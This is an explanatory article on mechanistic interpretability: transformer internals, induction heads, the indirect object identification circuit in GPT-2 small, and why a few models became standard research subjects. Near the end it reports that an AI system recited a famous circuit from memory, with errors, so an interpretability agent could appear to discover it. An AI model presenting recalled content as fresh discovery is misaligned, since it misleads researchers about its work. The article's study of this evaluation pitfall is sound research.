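# Which models interpretability research studies, and how far findings from one model apply to others

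## What a model organism is, and what a claim about transformers covers

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do and how they combine to produce its outputs. Researchers in the field today mostly study large language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all of these models share one basic design, the transformer. A typical study examines one model or a handful, and whether its findings apply to other models depends on what the models have in common.

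### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's own vector, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back.

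A layer has two parts. Its attention heads work in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes every position separately. Write h(l) for the residual stream at one position after layer l, a(l) for the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and m(l) for the output of its MLP. Then

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

and after the last layer L the stream is simply the starting vector plus everything that any component has added:

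h(L) = h(0) + Σ [a(l) + m(l)], summed over l = 1 to L.

A final matrix turns h(L) into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and higher scores become higher probabilities. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the input to each part.) Because each head's output is a separate term in a sum, researchers can study a head's contribution by deleting its term and measuring how much worse the prediction gets, a procedure called ablation. The deletion also changes the input to every later layer, so this measurement does not isolate the head's direct effect.

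A head works in three steps. It first multiplies the stream vector x at every position j by a matrix W_V, which gives a value vector v_j. For the current position i, it then takes a weighted average of these, r_i = Σ A_ij v_j, where the attention weights A_ij sum to one. Finally, it multiplies r_i by a second matrix, W_O, and adds the product to the stream. The attention weights come from other matrices, which compare position i with each position available to it. So different weights determine where a head takes information from and what it copies.

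The number of layers, the number of heads, the width of the stream and the wiring make up a transformer's architecture, which engineers choose. The numbers inside W_V, W_O and the other matrices are learned weights, which start out random and which training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) covers a series of models from the AI company Anthropic. The smallest had 4 layers, a stream 512 numbers wide and 13 million weights, and the largest had 40 layers, a stream 5,120 wide and 13 billion weights (not counting the token vectors). Each network had its full architecture before training, but interpretability researchers look for what it learned, which is in the weights.

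### Two meanings of "model organism"

In biology, a model organism is a species that many laboratories study in depth, largely to learn about other species. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the bacterium *E. coli*, fruit flies, mice and macaque monkeys as examples. Studying the same species makes some research easier. For example, biologists can more easily image certain kinds of neural activity in mice because they already have hypotheses about which proteins to make fluorescent. Laboratories can also check new results against many earlier ones.

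AI researchers use "model organism" for two quite different things. Sharkey and colleagues mean a network that many studies share as their subject, and they ask which network should play the role in interpretability that the fruit fly plays in biology. They say a good candidate would be open, need little compute to run, be representative of other systems, and be available in several copies from a repeatable training process. They report no consensus on which network that is. Researchers have mostly used networks that meet some of these criteria, such as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A plainer name for a pretrained model in this role is *default subject*.

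*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses "model organism" in the other sense, to mean a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to behave in some undesired or unnatural way, as a testbed for interpretability methods. *Planted-behaviour model* is the clearer term. Because its builders know what behaviour they planted, they can test whether a method finds it. With a default subject, nobody knows the answer in advance, and the model's value depends on how much it resembles other models.

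The distinction between model organisms and models that still need explaining is not always clear. Sharkey and colleagues also count among their model organisms a small transformer trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). Its makers chose the task, but they understood only afterwards that the network had solved it with a Fourier transform.

### Model instances, single cases and general laws

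A single trained network, such as GPT-2, is a very different kind of thing from the transformer architecture, so it helps to have a separate term for it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a *model instance* by its architecture, starting weights and training data. Changing any of these gives another instance, so two runs of the same design on the same data are different instances if they start from different random weights. The definition does not include the length of training, so a single instance passes through many checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights at particular moments and can differ a good deal.

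Trott also borrows an old distinction between *idiographic* research, which describes an individual case, and *nomothetic* research, which looks for general laws. Suppose a study finds that head 1 in layer 3 and head 2 in layer 4 together carry out some task in GPT-2. That may be a complete answer for someone who wants to know how GPT-2 works, but it is useless as a general law because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. In a retrained copy, head 7 would be as likely as head 1 to carry out the task. A general claim therefore has to specify what should recur and across which models. Researchers might match components by function alone, or also by, for instance, depth in the network or moment in training; Trott lists five such ways. Trott thinks most interpretability research has nomothetic aims, even though it studies only a few particular instances.

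### Induction heads

The induction head is the component with the longest record of such claims. Elhage and colleagues first described it in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. If the text so far contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. An attention head compares the contents of positions, and by default a position contains information about its own token but not the one before it. So a head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, first copies a record of the preceding token into each position. The position that holds B now also records that A came before it. When A appears a second time, the induction head in the later layer attends to the position with that record and copies B into the prediction. A one-layer transformer has no earlier head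 to write the record, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour, so researchers can identify them in large models without tracing any weights. They feed the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time, and its output raises that token's score. The tokens are random so that the model cannot rely on memorised pairings. The same behaviour appears with names in ordinary text. During the short stretch of training in which induction heads formed, the models became much better at completing a repeated "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" both times it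 had appeared before.

### From one checkpoint to all transformers

Take the claim that a model contains induction heads, and widen its subject a step at a time.

At its narrowest, a claim about transformers covers one checkpoint of one model, and it may not hold for checkpoints saved earlier in training. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, somewhere between one and five billion tokens into training, so a checkpoint saved before then has none.

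The smallest extension of a claim about one model is to another with the same design and training data but a different random seed. Olsson and colleagues trained each of their 34 models only once, so their results don't test this. The available evidence is a comment at the end of their paper by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His group found induction heads "reliably appearing" in two-layer models without MLPs, though he doesn't say how many runs they did. They also tested how well the textbook description fits. When they replaced the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token, they recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and a rule that also covered two-token matches added another 10%, leaving about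 a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

Olsson and colleagues provide far more evidence on model size. Their models range from one layer to 40, and all those with more than one layer form induction heads. The heads form during the same period of training in which *in-context learning* increases sharply. In-context learning here means that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near its beginning, measured as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th. That difference grows from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 and then stays there, at every size. From this the paper develops a bolder hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The evidence that large models mostly rely on induction heads is quite different from the evidence that they have them. The researchers removed heads only in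 small models. For the large ones, where they had about 15 checkpoints per model, they grade their own evidence for the hypothesis as medium and correlational.

As a statement about behaviour, the claim has held up well in other model families, which have different designs and data. Tom Lieberum applied the definition to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reported them in one model each from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen families. The claim is weaker as a statement about mechanism, because models from two families can pass the same test using different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 has a second way to build an induction head, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its *position*, and the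 induction head then moves one place forward from there. Anthropic's models could not do this because their design does not add position information to the residual stream.

How much a model depends on these heads varies too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that three or four heads are causally necessary for copying repeated random sequences in each of three models with about a billion active weights (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE). *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads from each of several models eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain under study. Both results can be right, since the two papers chose their heads by different rules and mostly tested different models. But the range is too wide for "induction heads do the copying" to be a good summary of transformers in general.

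A transformer's design can also affect how much its in-context learning depends on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard transformer with models that gain layers during training and with models that run some layers repeatedly. When enough induction heads were removed, both unusual designs lost more of their in-context learning than the standard one did. In all the models, learning a task from a few examples suffered less from removing induction heads than from removing function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate.

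The claim that all transformers form induction heads is false, because models with one layer do not form them. A head in a one-layer model lacks information about each token's predecessor. Olsson and colleagues confirmed that this was the reason by mixing the predecessor into the information that a head compares. With that change, one-layer models showed the same jump in in-context learning as deeper models. The claim should therefore be limited to transformers with at least two attention layers, or some substitute for the second. It may also need a condition on training data. The small Anthropic models behaved the same way when trained only on books, but Lieberum guessed that induction depends more on how useful it is for predicting a given dataset than on the network.

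Each of these steps needs its own evidence. Testing forty sizes of one model family would not show whether a finding holds in another family, and testing ten families with one training run each would leave the effect of the random seed unknown.

### The universality hypothesis

Claims that findings apply across models rest on a conjecture older than the work on language models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* for networks that classify images: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to some property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The researchers called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for the border between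 coarse and fine texture, in several image networks with different designs, including AlexNet and InceptionV1. They wrote that a proper test would have to show that the features are the same, not merely correlated, and then that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network.

People have since read the hypothesis in stronger and weaker ways. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, takes it to mean that there is something like a best way to do a given task, and that models with similar designs, tasks and data will tend to converge on it. He separates this from the bolder idea that a finite and fairly small family of circuits reflects deep principles of how networks learn, and he thinks that idea is probably false.

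Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could continue if the universality hypothesis failed, but that it would become a different kind of work. If the hypothesis is largely true, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in model after model. If it is largely false, they would have to concentrate on a few models of special importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year. If it is partly true, some lessons would carry over between models, and researchers would have to learn the others from scratch each time.

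## Why a few models became the usual subjects

Interpretability researchers mostly study models that someone else built for another purpose. Developers release models to serve particular research or commercial interests, so the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, as Trott points out. Most studies use only a few of the available models, largely because of when those models came out, how little compute they take to run, and how much earlier researchers had already found in them.

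### The succession of default subjects

The first of the usual subjects was InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Olah and colleagues studied its features and circuits in a series of articles. In *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), the AI safety company Conjecture summarised discussions with researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere. The post describes InceptionV1 as the "model system", or default subject, of early work on image classifiers, and reports that no such system had yet emerged for transformers.

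Researchers who study grammar already had a usual subject in BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT reads text in both directions to fill in missing words, whereas GPT-style (or "causal") models read from left to right and predict the next token. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on what transformers learn about syntax, with a cut-off of July 2025. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in those papers, and BERT with its variants for 58%. The review attributes this to BERT's early availability, strong performance and suitability for many different questions. It also found that causal models had overtaken BERT in recent years.

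GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, was an obvious replacement. It predicts the next token, as the models behind chatbots do, and its weights are public. The smallest version, GPT-2 small, has only 117 million weights. Pythia, released in 2023 by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, was unusual because it was designed for research on how models develop. EleutherAI released checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers could study when a component appeared as well as whether the finished model had it.

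Researchers moved to Gemma (from Google), Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) because GPT-2 small can't do most of the tasks they now want to explain, and a model that can't do a task has no circuit for that task to study. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, tested four public models on several tasks without giving them worked examples. On easy school science questions, Llama-3.1 8B got 93% right, Gemma-2 2B 79%, Qwen-2.5 0.5B 73% and GPT-2 small 3%. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so GPT-2 small must usually have failed to produce an answer in the required form. On addition with numbers of up to two digits, it scored zero, while Llama scored 96%.

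Nobody seems to have published a field-wide count of the models that interpretability papers use. The closest is the syntax review, in which the four most-studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and the multilingual mBERT) supply 62% of the results. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists papers by the component they examine and the techniques they use, but not by model. Any ranking for 2026 is therefore partly guesswork. GPT-2 small is still in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) is a new study of it. The recent work on induction heads used Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen. The main recent releases of interpretability tools are for Gemma and Qwen. Researchers now seem to use GPT-2 small mainly to try out methods, Pythia to study training, and the commercial families (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) when they need a more capable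 model.

AI companies also study models whose weights they don't release. Olsson and colleagues tracked induction heads in Anthropic's in-house transformers. Anthropic later extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet (in 2024) and traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku (in 2025), both commercial models. Outsiders can prompt Claude but can't read its activations or remove one of its heads. They can test the same methods on an open model such as Gemma, but failing to find a circuit there would not show that Anthropic was wrong about Claude.

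### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known result about GPT-2 small concerns how it completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification*. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, tried to explain how the model does this. They chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

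"Interpretability in the Wild" used prompts built from 15 sentence templates, filled in with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a short hand-made list. Each filled-in word was a single token. The paper's main measure was the logit difference, which is the correct name's score minus the other name's score. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

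#### Tracing the circuit backwards

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so there were 144 heads to sort through. Because ablation mixes up direct and indirect effects, Wang and colleagues introduced a technique called path patching, which isolates the influence of one head on one destination. The destination can be the final logits or the input to a particular later head. It works as follows:

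1. Run the model on a task prompt, and on a second prompt with the same template but three unrelated names. Save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the task prompt again with the chosen head's output replaced by its output from the second prompt. Hold all other heads at their saved values, and let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record what the destination receives in this run.
4. Run the task prompt a last time, give the destination that recorded input, and let everything after it compute normally.

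If the logit difference drops, the direct path from the head to the destination was carrying information the task needs. Wang and colleagues first found the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on back towards the input.

Three heads near the end of the network, which the researchers called name movers, had a large positive effect on the logits. At the last word of the prompt, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59 and seemed to copy whatever they attended to. To check this, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, passed it through each head's value and output matrices, and looked at the resulting logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

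Path patching into the name movers' queries (the vectors a head uses to choose where to attend) revealed four heads that make them attend to Mary instead of John. The researchers called these S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject, John. These heads attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first. Further patching showed that they get their information from heads that detect repeated names. The whole circuit has seven classes of heads.

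| Class | Number of heads | Role in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, and pass on a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
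| Name movers | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over the copying when researchers remove the name movers |

The numbers add up to 26, the figure in the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild*. The abstracts for its 2022 NeurIPS workshop version and its ICLR 2023 conference listing give 28. The full text names 26 heads individually, including one duplicate-token head and two induction heads that it describes as "fuzzy" because their attention is spread more widely. The paper also gives the circuit's size as 1.1%, which is its share of all pairs of a head and a token position; the circuit includes 18% of the heads.

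#### What the heads pass to one another

The S-inhibition heads could be telling the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, in which the name, the position or both pointed the wrong way. The results fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

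Here P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the wrong one. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. Position matters more than twice as much as identity. With both signals reversed, the logit difference fell to −3.16, so the model predicted "John" over "Mary" by nearly as large a margin as it had predicted "Mary" over "John".

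The induction heads also have an unexpected role. They attend in the usual way, but later heads use the position of the earlier "John" rather than the word that followed it. A label based on the heads' behaviour on random repeated tokens would describe their attention pattern correctly but would be wrong about how the model uses it here.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, they expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, the backup name movers, took over. Of the eight backups the paper lists, four behave much like name movers even in the intact model, and the other four vary in behavior. The researchers guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop spares, but they did not test this.

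#### How well the explanation held up

F(C) is the average logit difference when only the heads in a circuit C work normally. Every other head gives its average output over prompts with three unrelated names, which keeps the sentence structure but removes the information about who is who. Setting these outputs to zero instead gave noisier results, perhaps because later components rely on the average. The whole model M has an F(M) of 3.56, and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. The paper calls this property faithfulness.

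Faithfulness was a weak test, because even a 13-head circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model. So the researchers added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to still match after both lose any set of heads in the circuit. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one class, while the 13-head circuit did visibly worse. But when they searched head by head for the most damaging sets, they found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The larger circuit did no better than the smaller one on this search, so it evidently leaves out something the model uses.

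A third criterion, minimality, is that every head in the circuit is needed. Each head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference in some setting, though the effect of the weakest heads was small.

Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to make a prediction. If GPT-2 small identifies John as the subject because his name is repeated, then repeating Mary's name should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the errors did not come simply from adding a sentence. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

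Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the task impossible. They don't explain why, or what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads that affect the logits directly, but some of these did not attend to the names. They nevertheless expected the phenomena they had described to turn up elsewhere, and they drew the comparison with model organisms in biology themselves.

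In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. With so few available, it was bound to attract people who needed a known circuit to work with.

### How a default subject reinforces itself

Later researchers reused the task, the measurements and the circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives reasons for returning to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and researchers can compare new findings with what they already know about the circuit. The study also needed a model that sometimes fails, and GPT-2 small was right on 79.7% of prompts.

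That figure seems inconsistent with Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, and Mueller and colleagues report a third, 92%, for the same model on their version of the task. The three studies used different sets of prompts. Wang and colleagues counted a prompt as correct if the right name scored higher than the other name, while Mueller and colleagues used a stricter test in which the model had to generate its answer. Studying the same model makes results easier to compare, but studies of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification still don't all run the same experiment.

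MIB also reworked the test of faithfulness. For a circuit C in a network N, it defines

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that achieves nothing scores 0 and one that matches the network scores 1. Because the result depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows, MIB measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It then reports two numbers: the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that perform well, and the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the full network. The difference between them matters for components like the negative name movers. Leaving those out can improve a circuit's performance while making it a worse description of GPT-2 small.

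Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model to carry out a known circuit for indirect object identification. Because they know the circuit, they can check directly whether a method finds the right connections, which they can't do in the four public models. A task first used to study GPT-2 small has thus become a standard test for interpretability methods, with public leaderboards. A team proposing a method now has a reason to run it on the same models as other teams.

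GPT-2 small also became a common subject partly because it is cheap to run. At four bytes per weight, it takes up less than half a gigabyte of memory and runs on an ordinary laptop processor, while Llama-3.1 8B needs about 32 gigabytes at the same precision. The savings add up quickly in path patching, which requires several runs for every head and every destination, over hundreds of prompts.

The available software also favored the same few models. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda began under the name EasyTransformer, lets researchers read and change a model's activations while it runs. An older tutorial for it, *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, loads GPT-2 small and lists more than 40 available models. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports that developers had to rewrite each new architecture to fit the library's own version of a transformer, so support lagged behind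 the models people wanted to study and requests piled up. Researchers who were short of time therefore had a reason to choose an older model.

TransformerLens has now mostly removed the obstacle of limited model support. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps a model's original code and attaches a standard interface to it. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, while version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen families. Earlier versions also rescaled and centred a model's weights on loading. The new version does so only if the user turns on a compatibility mode, which matters when repeating old work. Even so, the first example in the TransformerLens instructions still loads GPT-2 small.

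Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had a similar effect on newer models. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature is easier to interpret than a single neuron. Each SAE fits one place in one model, so covering a whole model means training dozens, and most researchers would rather download them. SAEs for GPT-2 small are available to download. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this to every layer of Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. It also added transcoders, which imitate what a component computes instead of rewriting its activations, and tools that span several layers. According to Google's download page, the collection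 covers chat versions as well as base models.

Alibaba followed in 2026 with Qwen-Scope. The Daily Pac's *Qwen AI Releases Qwen-Scope* (2026) counts 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. According to Qwen, one of these is the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 base model. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, hosts part of the collection. Outside groups have also released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, but the developers of Gemma and Qwen supply the tools themselves. A developer that wants researchers to study its model can in this way make it the easiest one to choose.

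It is less clear whether these are the right tools. In MIB's tests of how well methods locate a particular variable inside a model, SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method that learns from labelled examples did best. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had given basic SAE research a lower priority. Researchers will still choose Gemma because SAEs already exist for it, and that choice then influences which method they use.

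### What a good subject would look like

Sharkey and colleagues' criteria are that a model should be open, runnable with little compute, representative, and available in several copies from a repeatable training process. Conjecture's 2022 post has much the same criteria and gives more of the reasoning. Copies trained from different random seeds let researchers distinguish regular features of the design from accidents of one run. A model's makers should release many checkpoints and a record of the data used at each step so that others can repeat the training exactly.

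The criteria conflict. Retraining a model ten times is practical only if the model is small, but small models are less capable and may well work differently from larger ones. Conjecture gives SoLU networks as another example, since their design makes their neurons easier to interpret but almost nobody deploys these networks. Conjecture concluded that the field probably needs several model systems of different sizes.

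The table scores six candidates. The last column is a judgement based on each model's age and abilities, and the other columns follow from what the developers released.

| Model | Open weights | Cheap to run | Several seeds | Repeatable training | Resembles current models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | Yes | Yes | No | No, data unreleased | Poorly |
| Pythia | Yes | Yes, at small sizes | Yes, at small sizes | Yes | Poorly |
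| OLMo 2 | Yes | Fairly, from 1B | No, one main run per size | Yes | Fairly well |
| Gemma 3 | Yes, after registration | Yes, at small sizes | No | No, data unreleased | Well |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes, after registration | No, 8B and up | No | No, data unreleased | Fairly well |
| Qwen3 | Yes | Yes, at small sizes | No | No, data unreleased | Well |

GPT-2 small is a poor choice by these criteria. It is open and takes little compute to run, but it meets almost none of the other criteria. Pythia does best on everything except resemblance to current models, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best compromise for anyone who doesn't need extra seeds. Trott recommends both for testing whether findings generalise. Neither list of criteria includes how much is already known about a model, which is GPT-2 small's main advantage.

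Studying the same model lets researchers check each other's results. Wang and colleagues made specific claims about numbered attention heads in GPT-2 small, and anyone with a laptop can load the same weights and test them, whereas biologists can't give every laboratory an identical mouse. A shared model also helps researchers test new methods. If a new method fails to find the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the failure is informative because several other methods can find them.

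But the circuit's fame can also make it a poor test for AI systems that carry out interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when simply asked about the circuit, described the name movers and S-inhibition heads from memory. It wrongly credited the paper to Anthropic, and as examples of induction heads it gave one of the main ones and one of the fuzzy ones. An agent that appears to discover this circuit may just be repeating what it has read, including any errors, so a less famous circuit would be a better test.

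The convenience of a subject also affects which questions researchers ask. Redwood Research coined the phrase "streetlight interpretability" for work on models or behaviours that seem easy to interpret, after the man who looks for his keys where the light is. Indirect object identification is an example, since researchers chose it partly for its tidy solution. GPT-2 small makes the problem worse because it can do little beyond tasks like this. Graichen and colleagues found that syntax research is also narrow, with most studies testing English and most looking at phenomena, such as agreement and parts of speech, that existing tools handle easily.

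A heavily studied model may also have quirks that other models don't share. If GPT-2 small has backup name movers because it was trained with dropout, a researcher who had studied only that model would expect them even in models trained without dropout. More studies of GPT-2 small wouldn't correct the mistake, because they would all find the backups.

The value of studying the same model as other researchers depends on the study's purpose. Comparing two methods requires running them on the same model, and GPT-2 small is still useful for that. But a tenth study of GPT-2 small adds very little to the first nine as evidence for a claim about transformers in general. Mueller and colleagues' choices in MIB reflect this. They kept GPT-2 small and two heavily studied tasks, but added Qwen-2.5, which researchers had not yet studied extensively, and two tasks that had received little or no attention.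 They said they were worried that researchers working on the same tasks can keep improving their scores on a narrow set of examples without getting better at anything else.

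## How pretraining and fine-tuning make a checkpoint

A researcher who chooses to study GPT-2 small or Gemma downloads a checkpoint. Most checkpoints come from pretraining alone or from pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text, and fine-tuning turns the base model into one that answers questions or follows instructions. What outsiders can find out about a model is limited by how much its developer publishes about this training, which varies greatly.

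### Pretraining step by step

Before pretraining, the developer needs a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. To build GPT-2's, OpenAI started with the 256 possible values of a byte, made the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text into a new token, and repeated this 50,000 times. One more token marks the end of a document, which brings the vocabulary to 50,257. Vocabularies differ between models, so a first name that is one token in GPT-2 may be two in Llama. Anyone who repeats the indirect object identification experiment on a new model therefore has to check the list of names again.

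A random number generator then fills the model's matrices with small values. The seed determines these values and usually the order of the training text. At this point the model gives every token in the vocabulary roughly the same probability.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, published nearly all the settings they used, so their models are a good example of the remaining steps. Their training text is the Pile, a public collection of English documents. The software shuffles the documents, joins them end to end and cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens. The model reads 2,048 of these, and the extra token gives the last position a next token to predict. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that a sequence can contain several unrelated documents and that attention heads can attend across the boundaries between them. Each training step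 uses a batch of 1,024 sequences, or 2,097,152 predictions.

At every position in the batch, the model gives a probability for each possible next token. The loss is the average penalty for giving the right token too little:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here θ is all the weights, x_t is the token that actually comes next, and the sum runs over the N predictions in the batch. A token that the model gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 nats to the sum, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. An untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary has an average loss of about ln(50,257), or 10.8. The loss depends only on how good the predictions are. Nobody specifies induction heads or name movers in advance. These components form because they lower the loss, or as a by-product of something else that does.

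The software next calculates the gradient g, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The simplest update moves each weight a little the other way, θ ← θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Pythia uses a refinement called Adam, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square:

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

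Dividing by √v evens out the step sizes, so that weights with small gradients also move. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects m and v for having started at zero.)

The learning rate changes during training. It rises quickly from near zero in a warm-up phase and then falls along a cosine curve:

η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) [1 + cos(πt/T)]

where t counts steps after the warm-up and T is the number of steps until the end. Pythia's peak rate is 0.0006 for the 160-million-weight model and 0.00012 for the 12-billion-weight one, and both fall to a tenth of their peak. Halfway through, the rate is still about 55% of the peak. A checkpoint from that point therefore differs from the final checkpoint of a model that was always going to stop there, since the second model would have spent its last steps making much smaller adjustments.

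Pythia's 154 checkpoints cover just under 300 billion tokens of training. They come from step 0, from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and from every thousandth step up to 143,000. The gaps are still wide for events early in training. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between one and five billion tokens, and only three of Pythia's checkpoints fall in that range.

Newer models go through more stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three. The first uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. The second, "midtraining", uses 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. The third extends the length of text the model can handle, using 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-weight model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-weight model. The midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked-out reasoning, so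 the Olmo 3 base models have already been trained on some of what fine-tuning will teach. For the 32-billion-weight model, the developers ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the resulting weights, so no single sequence of updates leads to the finished model.

### The size of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, a vocabulary of 50,257 and room for 1,024 positions. These dimensions are enough to work out how many weights it has.

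| Part | Calculation | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token vectors | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position vectors | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention, 12 layers | 12 × (4 × 768² + 4 × 768) | 28,348,416 |
| MLPs, 12 layers | 12 × (2 × 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 768) | 56,669,184 |
| Layer normalisation | 25 × 2 × 768 | 38,400 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

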